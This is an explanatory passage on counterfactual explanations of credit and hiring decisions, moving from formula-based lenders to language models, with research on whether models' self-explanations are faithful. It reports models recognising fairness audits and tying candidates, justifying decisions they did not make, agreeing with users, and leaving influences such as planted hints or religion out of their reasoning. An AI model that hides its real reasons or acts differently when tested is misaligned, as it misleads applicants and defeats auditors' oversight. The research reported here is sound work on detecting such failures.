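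Grouping similar explanations makes their consistency easier to check. SHAP is guaranteed to be perfectly consistent, but its estimated consistency on census data was only 0.02 because its exact numbers rarely repeated. One way of rounding the numbers raised the estimate to 0.95. A consumer group that collected refusal letters would have the same difficulty if each letter named a different income to the exact euro.

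Even the ranking of methods can change with the population. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the census data into two groups with different proportions of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods in one group (0.93) and SHAP was in the other (0.89). A lender that tested its explanations on last year's applicants would have to test them again after entering a new market.

### Searching for the nearest approval

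Instead of testing an explanation after the fact, a lender can search directly for changes that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a method that reverses the usual process of training. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Their search holds the model fixed and adjusts the applicant's features until the score reaches a target. It looks for the altered application x′ that solves

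min over x′, max over λ: λ × (s(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

Here s(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, t is the target score and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original application. The first term falls to zero when the score reaches the target. The software gradually raises λ, increasing the penalty for missing the target, until it finds an altered application whose score is close enough. Starting the search from several random points can produce different answers.

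For the imaginary applicant, who has 7 points and needs 10, three changes to a single feature would be enough:

- an income of €45,000, which is €15,000 more
- no missed payments, which is one fewer
- 7 years of credit history, which is three more

Combinations work too, such as an income of €35,000 with 6 years of history. To pick the nearest answer, the software has to compare euros with years and payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies:

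d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the median for that feature. Adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter few features, which are easier to explain. Squaring them would favour small changes to many features.

The nearest answer then depends on the lender's other customers. The table compares two hypothetical groups of customers scored with the same formula.

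| Change | Typical variation, first group | Distance | Typical variation, second group | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 more income | €20,000 | 0.75 | €10,000 | 1.5 |
| One fewer missed payment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three more years of history | 2 years | 1.5 | 6 years | 0.5 |

The lender would tell the applicant about her income if it used the first group and about her credit history if it used the second, even though neither she nor the formula has changed. The calculation can also fail. If more than half of the customers have never missed a payment, the typical variation for missed payments is zero, and the software would have to divide by zero. The lender then has to choose another scale, and that choice determines how near an answer about missed payments appears.

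Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance formula matters, using a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search gave an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. It tended to change grade averages because they cover a much narrower numerical range than exam scores, so changes to them counted as small. With the distance formula above, it changed exam scores instead of grade averages, and also changed the race of the Black students.

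The search must also be limited to possible cases. In image recognition, similar searches find changes that are too slight for a person to notice but make a system assign the picture to a different class. The altered pictures are very close to the original, but they don't give a person a useful explanation. Wachter and colleagues therefore consider it at least as important for the altered case to be possible as for it to be close to the original. They also recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, because the closest one may concern a correct fact that the person can't change.

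### Advice about the real world

A counterfactual about a model can be true without being a good prediction about the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to a statement about someone's beliefs. If a person trusts Capricorns, "he would trust you less if you weren't a Capricorn" may be true, although your birth month has no bearing on your honesty. Similarly, "with an income of €45,000 you would have got the loan" describes the lender's formula. It doesn't mean that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay, or that she will get the loan once she earns that much.

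Their method changes each feature separately and ignores how one fact affects another. They defend this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their files, and mistakes are often independent of each other. If a clerk types the wrong income, the recorded credit history stays the same. Holding everything else fixed is therefore right for someone correcting an error, but it works much less well for someone who wants to change her circumstances and apply again.

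Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, examined what has to be true for advice based on counterfactual explanations to work. People can change a feature only indirectly, by doing things that may affect it. Someone told to "increase your income", for example, could ask for a raise, work longer hours or find a new job.

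These actions often affect other features. Suppose a lender considers both income and time in the current job. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets her time in the job to zero, so the lender may refuse her again even though she now earns the income it named. If she waits for a raise instead, both features improve and she may need less income than the lender said. Waiting could also help with the imaginary lender, where two more years of credit history would lower the income the applicant needs from €45,000 to €35,000. A lender that never mentions a second feature also gives the applicant no reason to avoid making it worse.

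Distances in the data also don't reflect how hard a change is. Barocas and colleagues describe two competing lenders with different training data. One lender's model treats $5,000 of annual income as equivalent to a year of work, while the other's uses $10,000. Neither figure measures the effort or time a particular person would need. Someone who needs money now can't wait for a longer work history, while another person might easily wait six months but find a raise almost impossible to get. Advice can also conflict with the rest of a person's life, for example by discouraging them from taking a job with better health insurance.

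The model may also change, because lenders retrain their models when the economy or borrowers' behaviour shifts. An applicant could do everything the lender suggested and then be judged by a different formula when she reapplies. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must keep. This would protect people who spend months following the advice, but a promise with no time limit would force a lender to keep using a formula it had good reason to abandon. A promise with an expiry date seems a fairer compromise.

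Even if the model stays the same, an applicant who overshoots the target in an explanation could end up worse off. For example, a learned model might score people who have spent two to four years in their job higher than those who have stayed for five or more. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that would qualify an applicant for an expensive loan may differ from those needed for a cheap one. A lender could truthfully describe the changes that lead to the loan that makes it the most money.

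Better advice would create its own problems. To know which changes were realistic, a lender might need information about the applicant's health, family and plans, which most people wouldn't want to share. The lender could instead offer many counterfactuals or let the applicant experiment with her own data, but with enough answers she could reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues therefore want companies to at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

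These objections are strongest when an applicant uses counterfactuals to find recourse, meaning a change she can make that would alter the decision. They matter less when she wants to contest a refusal and only needs to know which facts in her file to check. The choice of scale is a problem for both purposes, because it can determine which facts the explanation includes.

### Protected traits and proxies

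Changing only the recorded race can show that race affected a decision. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual explanation that doesn't change race doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the network used race for everyone, but the counterfactuals changed race only for Black students. A white student who saw only his own explanation would have had no sign that race was involved. Barocas and colleagues add that a search for easy changes may skip a trait because nobody can change it, even if that trait largely decided the case.

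Deleting the trait from the data may not solve the problem, because other features, called proxies, can stand in for it. For example, address could be a proxy for ethnicity if the imaginary lender doesn't record ethnicity but still makes its 3-point deduction for living in a certain district. If 80% of applicants from an ethnic minority live there and only 10% of other applicants do, the minority loses 2.4 points on average and everyone else loses 0.3, even though the lender could truthfully say that its formula has no term for ethnicity.

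A test that changes only the recorded ethnicity would find nothing here, because ethnicity is not recorded. Changing the address would reveal the deduction, and statistics on who lives in the district would reveal its unequal effect. With a learned model, even these checks may not be enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that shopping patterns and healthcare use can reveal a person's age, gender and social status. A model could reconstruct a trait from dozens of such details, none of which would change the decision on its own. Checking for this requires data on the trait itself.

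Sometimes the trait is impossible to isolate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that testing whether a security system that reads faces depends on gender would require a second face that was similar in every way except gender. People would disagree about which features to keep. The same difficulty arises if we ask how the lender would have treated the loan applicant had she been born into a different ethnic group. She might have lived elsewhere, attended another school and had a different income. Some fairness research requires the decision to stay the same in such a case, but checking this takes a model of how ethnicity affects the rest of a person's life, as well as access to the lender's system.

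"Did ethnicity matter?" therefore has at least two meanings. It can mean "would a different entry in the file have changed the outcome?" For the imaginary lender the answer is no, because deleting the trait guarantees it. The question can also mean "would she probably have had a better score as a member of another group?" The answer to that may well be yes, even with the trait deleted.

US credit law now uses a different test, based on intent. The amended commentary on Regulation B, as quoted by the National Consumer Law Center, prohibits neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers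 filed another lawsuit against the amendments.

Under this wording, an applicant could prove that her address cost her the loan and that the district deduction falls mostly on one ethnic group, and still lose her case. Changing the inputs can show what a system does with an address. To establish why the lender decided to use it, a court would need other evidence, such as internal emails, records of the alternatives the lender considered, or testimony from the people who chose the deduction.

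## Language models as decision makers: why testing the inputs is harder

Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads an applicant's letter about her finances and answers "approved" or "denied". A refused applicant can still ask whether she would have got the loan without the missed payment, and a checker can still delete the sentence about it and run the model again. But the result is harder to interpret than with the formula.

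In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered explanation feasible partly because engineers could vary a system's inputs "in a reproducible and robust manner". They noted that developers already tried to prevent tiny input changes from changing the output chaotically. Their approach also relies on a list of features, stored inputs and terms known in advance. Language models undermine some of these assumptions much more than others.

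| 2017 assumption | With a language model | Possible repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of features | Fails, since any phrase may count | Have the model fill in a form and score the form | The form leaves things out |
| Reproducible outputs | Fails by default | Turn off random sampling and fix the order of calculations | Slower processing; some providers don't allow it |
| Smooth behaviour under small changes | Often fails | Average over several wordings | Many more runs |
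| Stored inputs | Holds for the text, but the model may disappear | Keep full logs and a copy of the model | Storage, privacy risks and running one's own servers |
| Terms known in advance | Matters less than before | Have a model label stored texts later | People must check the labels |

### Which assumptions engineering can restore

Deleting the obvious personal details from a text doesn't produce a clean list of features. *Beyond the Name* (2026) examined how well language models could recover applicants' ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names. It cautions that recovering the background doesn't prove that the background affects hiring decisions. A company can get such a list by splitting the task. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues had four models grade CVs on seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and combined the grades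 by a fixed procedure. That procedure is as easy to inspect as the lender's formula, but the grades still come from a model that has read the whole CV.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, mainly because of sampling. An operator can often turn sampling off, but on a shared server the outputs may still vary. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that servers process requests in batches and that batch size affects the order of the additions. An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

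The company wrote software that keeps the order constant. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the software produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Not every lender can use this fix, because customers can't turn sampling off in some reasoning models. The rounding errors matter most in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

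A perfectly reproducible model can still respond unpredictably to small changes in its input. Laya, one of the models that Ul Haq and colleagues tested, gave identical scores in every run. But adding a line with a name, gender, ethnicity or region of origin usually lowered a candidate by a rank or two, almost regardless of what the line said, and moved 12–24% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that reordering the possible answers changed 38–73% of some models' choices, while repeating the test changed only about 0.5%. A checker can average the results over many orders and wordings, but no applicant was assessed by that average.

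Storing the application is easy, but the lender also has to keep its instructions to the model, the settings and the model itself. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may replace a model without changing its name. Providers also retire old models. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had to leave GPT-3.5 out of a follow-up experiment because OpenAI had retired it. A lender that runs a downloadable model on its own machines avoids both problems.

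Testing a newer version of a model is a poor substitute for testing the original. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. A model from 2023 favoured the white names by 2.12 percentage points. The later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of the Black names.

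The last assumption has become less important, because a language model can read stored letters and label them with a term that first comes up in court. But the labels may be more reliable for some categories than for others. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group suggested by a résumé, the models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They did so only 8% of the time for white versions, mostly because they answered that the group couldn't be determined.

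### Changing one attribute in a text

A job applicant's CV might list her as captain of the women's rugby team at an expensive private university. Deleting the line removes a sign of her sex, but also evidence of leadership, a hobby and perhaps family wealth. Changing "women's" to "men's" keeps the evidence of leadership, but her name may then contradict the rest of the CV. For the lender's formula, "the same applicant with no missed payment" described exactly one case, but "the same CV from a man" describes many possible texts, which the language model may treat differently.

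Names are ambiguous too. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, calls their signal "composite", because a name can suggest both cultural background and social class, and some names are much more common in training data than others. If swapping the name changes the decision, we know the name mattered, but not which of these factors was responsible.

Researchers can separate some signals by combining them in every possible way. Keita and colleagues added male or female details to 2,484 anonymous résumés, kept the work history, education and skills the same, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. On average, every model estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. But the versions also described the candidates differently. For example, one man was a "technical lead" and his female counterpart was a "people manager".

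The researchers therefore added the two missing combinations for 300 of the résumés: a male name with the female-coded description, and the reverse. The table shows how much each change raised the estimates of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
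| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |

The test found no sign that a male name raised GPT-4o-mini's estimate. Changing everything at once would have made the effect of the wording look like an effect of gender. The design still doesn't isolate gender completely, because someone could reasonably consider "technical lead" a better qualification than "people manager".

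Edits can also have an effect simply because they alter the text. A checker should therefore compare two edited versions with each other, as well as with the original. If she had only added a woman's name to a CV and run Laya, the drop in rank would have looked like discrimination against women, even though a man's name would also have lowered it.

The edit is cleaner when the model reads labelled fields. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. A second version of each application replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. The applicant's own finances stayed the same. Three of the four small open models tested refused the original versions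 significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood.

The models ran without sampling, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Telling a model to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce the differences. However, a real lender might never give its model the minority share, and larger models may behave differently.

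Another approach is to test a concept, such as leadership, inside the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mentioned early work on weighing such general terms. In a typical test, the checker collects some texts that show leadership and some that don't, and finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that best separates the two groups. She then shifts the numbers for one application slightly in that direction and sees how the output changes. This avoids awkward rewriting but requires access to the model's internals. The direction will also reflect any other difference between the two groups of texts. If most of the leadership examples come from men's CVs, it will partly represent gender.

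Language models may also respond to signs that they are being tested, which a formula can't do. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models rank sets of four applications that were identical except for the names. The models gave all four the same rank every time. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But the ties made the test useless for finding one, so the researchers had to hide the comparison among applications of varying quality.

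### Telling an effect from chance

Suppose the model approves the applicant's letter with probability 0.30, and the version without the missed payment with probability 0.45. A checker runs each version once. The probability that the two results differ is

0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.48

If she runs the original letter twice, the two results differ with probability 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42. She therefore learns almost nothing about the missed payment from seeing two different results, even though the difference looks like a strong effect.

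Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why the two figures are so close. The probability that two texts get different results is the average of the probabilities that each text differs from itself, plus the square of the gap between their approval probabilities. Two runs of the edited letter differ with probability 0.495, so the calculation is

(0.42 + 0.495) ÷ 2 + 0.15² = 0.4575 + 0.0225 = 0.48

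The 15-point gap adds only about 2 points to the disagreement. Two runs on the edited letter even disagree more often than a run on the edited letter and a run on the original, so a checker who used only the edited letter as her baseline might conclude that the missed payment didn't matter.

Counting approvals works better. To detect a gap between approval probabilities p and q, the checker needs roughly this many runs of each text:

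n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The two constants give her an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. With these constants, n is about 160 for 0.30 and 0.45, but almost 1,400 for 0.30 and 0.35.

Repeated runs needn't be expensive. Ul Haq and colleagues paid $9.65 per 1,000 CV evaluations with GPT-6.1 Sol and $0.79 with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. At those prices, 320 runs would cost about $3 with Sol or 25 cents with Luna. The bigger obstacle is that the applicant can't run the lender's model with the lender's instructions.

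Many decisions are also less random than the one in this example. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a medical system ten times on each of 16 invented patients and recorded six decisions per patient. Two runs disagreed 8.7% of the time on average, but 75 of the 96 decisions were the same in all ten runs, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. With loans, the inconsistent decisions would be those about borderline applicants, who probably have the most reason to ask what would have changed the outcome.

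The hiring study by Ul Haq and colleagues shows how chance can hide an effect. They scored the same 572 CVs for 11 jobs seven times and compared each run's top five candidates for each job with the top five by average score. On average, 18% of the top five differed with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna. Adding a line that revealed a candidate's gender, ethnicity or origin moved 4–15% of shortlisted candidates out of the top five with Sol and 25–50% with Luna. Reruns alone had a similar effect, so these figures aren't evidence of discrimination, but they don't rule it out either. The study also used only a few names per group.

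To compare groups, a checker can run each version once for many applicants and count which version does better. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests in tests of this kind on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as the largest demographic effect they measured.

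But an average can hide opposite effects on different people. In the study by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3 points overall. It gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, and the white name did better in roughly 1,460 of those. Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers turned off sampling but that doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

### When the decision is a probability

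With the lender's formula, "without the missed payment you would have got the loan" was either true or false. For the letter with approval probabilities of 0.30 and 0.45, it isn't obvious what would make the sentence true, because the edited letter would probably have led to a refusal too, and the original might have led to approval on another run.

We could try to hold the random draw fixed. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and approves the loan if the number is below the approval probability. If it refused the original letter, the number was at least 0.30. The edit would have reversed the refusal if the number was also below 0.45, which is true of 0.15 ÷ 0.70, or 21%, of refusals. If the software instead draws a new number for the edited letter, the share is 45%. Other ways of linking the two draws could raise it to 64% without changing either approval probability.

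A real language model uses a random number for every token, and one changed word can alter everything that follows. The lender could save the seed, the starting value that determines all these random numbers, and reuse it with the edited letter. If the lender also controlled the numerical variation, this would give a definite answer, but the answer might depend on how the software happens to use random numbers.

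It makes more sense to tell the applicant that her chance of approval would have been 45% instead of 30% without the missed payment. A checker can test this claim, and it doesn't depend on the random numbers in any one run. It also fits the EU Court of Justice's suggestion that a company explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result. But the lender would have to admit that luck played a part. For an applicant with a 70% chance of approval, bad luck may be the best explanation of a refusal. This would be especially awkward for a public agency because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, even when US courts defer to an agency's decision, the agency has to show that it wasn't arbitrary or random.

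A lender can reduce the role of luck, but this changes the decision rule. If the model answers with a single word, turning sampling off makes it always give the more probable answer. It would refuse both letters every time, so removing the missed payment would make no difference. If the probabilities of approval were instead 0.45 with the missed payment and 0.55 without it, the same edit would change the answer every time. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn against testing a system without sampling if it normally runs with it. Taking the majority of five runs is a compromise, and in their medical experiment it removed 39% of the disagreement. For our applicant, it would cut the chance of approval from 30% to 16%.

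The lender could also use a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. In tests by Ul Haq and colleagues, one such model, JEV, changed its verdict on only 0.7% of CVs between runs and cost $0.14 per 1,000 evaluations. A lender could compare JEV's probability with a fixed threshold, much as it once compared a score with 10 points, and a checker would need about one run of each letter instead of 160. JEV was nearly as accurate as the two GPT-6 models, but none of the three was very accurate. Given one suitable and one unsuitable candidate, they scored the suitable one higher only 63–65% of the time.

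## Language models explaining their own decisions

A lender that uses a language model could skip the reruns and ask the model why it refused the applicant's letter. The explanation would be immediate and in plain language, and it could cite any phrase in the letter, including one that nobody had thought to test. But nothing guarantees that such a self-explanation describes what led to the refusal.

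The model writes its explanation the same way it wrote the decision, by predicting one token after another. The second time, its input also includes the word "denied" and the question. Some of the numbers it computed while reading the letter can still influence what it writes, so the explanation may draw on whatever led to the refusal. But any common reason for refusing such an applicant would fit the conversation just as well. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training rewards a model for learning about the outside world, but not for predicting how it would behave in another conversation.

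Models also readily justify decisions they didn't make. Veldanda gave five models short scenarios that already included the outcome, such as a refused loan, and asked them only to explain it. The same models then justified the opposite outcome for the same person. So a fluent justification isn't evidence that the decision depended on the stated reasons.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites research in which asking a model for an explanation made its predictions less accurate. It also warns that models may give misleading reasons because they tend to agree with the user. An applicant who asks "Was it because of my age?" might be told yes even if her age did not affect the decision.

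Researchers test a model's explanation of its decision by working out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour and checking whether the model behaves that way. They use this indirect test because nobody can look up the model's true reasons.

### Edits that should reverse the decision

The most direct check is to have the model make a decision, then ask it for a counterfactual, an edited input that would make it decide the other way. The tester runs the edited input in a fresh conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one.

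Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks with few enough possible inputs to check them all. In one task, the model read a person's age and level of education and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education made 1,920 possible people. The researchers ran each model on all of them, so they knew the smallest edit that would change each answer.

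When the models could edit freely, 97% of their edits in the income task changed the answer, but most edits were far larger than necessary. In a similar task about house prices, o3 had to turn cheaper houses into ones it would value at over $1.5 million. In 46% of cases it returned the largest house the task allowed, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models tended to change too little, and only 36% of edits in the income task changed the answer. The table shows o3's results in the income task.

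| | Any edit allowed | Smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer | 100% | About 40% |
| Average overshoot of those edits, as a share of the largest possible distance | 16% | 2% |
| Edits that were the smallest possible | 4% | 26% |

Neither kind of answer would help the imaginary lender's applicant much. "You would have got the loan with an income of €300,000, 30 years of credit history and no missed payments" is true but useless. "You would have got the loan with an income of €32,000" would be useful if true, but if it is false, she might spend a year earning the extra €2,000 and be refused again.

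Mayne and colleagues found a likely cause of the failures in 30 samples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B. The reasoning never included an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited input, and it often described the original prediction as if a different model had made it. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised the model's success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable answers weren't the main problem, at least for the one model they checked for this, because 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Arithmetic wasn't the cause either, since the reasoning models almost always identified which of four alternatives was nearest to the original.

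A lender could get around this weakness by running each suggested edit through the model until one works. But the evidence would then come from the reruns, and the model would only suggest which edits to test.

Larger models seem to be better at editing a text so that their own answer about it reverses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The share of edits that reversed the model's own answer correlated with model size at 0.87. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in that share, after adjustment for task, model family and prompt. This rise can't continue for long, because six doublings would add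 72 points and the share can't exceed 100%.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. Larger models did better on this measure too. Prompting the model to identify the key evidence before editing it made the edits smaller and a better match for the human evidence, but they reversed the model's answer less often. A lender that chose its prompts by how sensible the explanations looked could therefore make the explanations less faithful without noticing.

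Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Their standard was harder to meet because they compared each edit with the smallest one that would work, which in a film review may be replacing "terrible" with "wonderful".

The task is also harder when the edit has to lead to one particular answer. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked them to make a small, realistic change to each question so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 25% of the 900 attempts succeeded. One successful edit changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87% of the original questions correctly, but only 63% of its edits succeeded. Language models, not doctors, judged whether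 the changes were realistic, and most of these judgments came from GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models tested.

None of these three studies included the strongest models of 2026, and Kalyvas and colleagues tested only older open ones. Current frontier models may well reverse their own answers more reliably. The results don't show whether they would also find the smallest change that reverses an answer, which matters more to someone who wants to know how close she came to a different decision.

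### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation can be useful even if the model can't identify the exact change that would reverse its decision. If the explanation is that missed payments counted heavily, a reader should be able to predict how the model would treat a similar applicant with no missed payments. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. The reader only has to predict the model's outputs, not work through its calculations as she would with a short formula.

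Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2024, using follow-up questions written by other language models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses an example from their work to show how such questions can go wrong. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader needs to know what it has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation doesn't cover.

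In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanation made people much more confident but hardly more accurate, which is worrying for anyone who receives a refusal letter.

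The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled volunteers who had been right at first. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

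*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives more encouraging results for newer models. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. The measure is the share of the readers' errors that the explanation removed:

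gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 83% with it, the gain is 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 32%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. It isn't clear that people would benefit as much. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model in the reader's role gained far more from explanations than the volunteers did, and its yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

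A plausible explanation might help readers even if it revealed nothing about the model itself. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3.0 points for the other four. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain something that a model from another family can't supply. But the replacement explanations still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model might have given.

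The average also includes some serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

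Overall, the models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, even though that example looks like an attempt to hide a preference. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Random variation in the models' outputs explained only part of the errors in the two models the researchers checked.

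These results make a reasonable case for treating self-explanations as leads to check. An examiner with access to the lender's model could ask it why it refused a letter. If the reply mentions a recent move, she can test versions of the letter with and without the move. If the reply turns out to be wrong, she has spent only a few cents on reruns. The applicant is in a much worse position because she can't run the test and has only the explanation to go on.

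### Reasons missing from the reasoning

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it, but it can still omit something important. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem by showing that models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length by putting hints in their prompts. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that the models did not always mention the hints they had used.

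Planted hints are becoming less useful for testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful, because newer models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated tests of faithfulness.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary details that affect language models' decisions about loans, jobs and university places. A language model reads some applications and suggests details that might matter. Software then creates two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and runs the tested model on both. A detail counts as a hidden influence if it has a statistically significant effect and the tested model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

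One such detail was a sentence about an applicant's religion. In 2,500 invented loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable when it refused him, but decided that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts when it approved him.

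This is good evidence that religion affected the decisions, but the 12.4% is harder to interpret. The reported effect and its significance level imply that about 350 decisions changed, roughly 225 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were due to chance, about as many of the 225 probably were too. Religion would then have caused only about a quarter of the changes, and a perfectly faithful model would have cited it in about a quarter of them. That is still twice the actual rate but below the 30% limit, so a faithful model could have failed this test.

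The models also cited many of the details that influenced them. In the hiring task, several models favoured women or applicants with typically Black names without giving this as a reason, but in other combinations of model and detail, the model did cite the detail. Across the three tasks, the models cited the detail in 83% of the combinations that didn't count as a hidden influence.

### Training models to report what influenced them

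Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models mention such influences more often. Their method works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and answers it again without the cue.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
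3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue influenced it.
4. Training makes reasoning that leads to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that leads to wrong ones less likely.

In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the training raised the share of cue-driven answers the second model could detect from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. Telling models to reason faithfully worked much less well.

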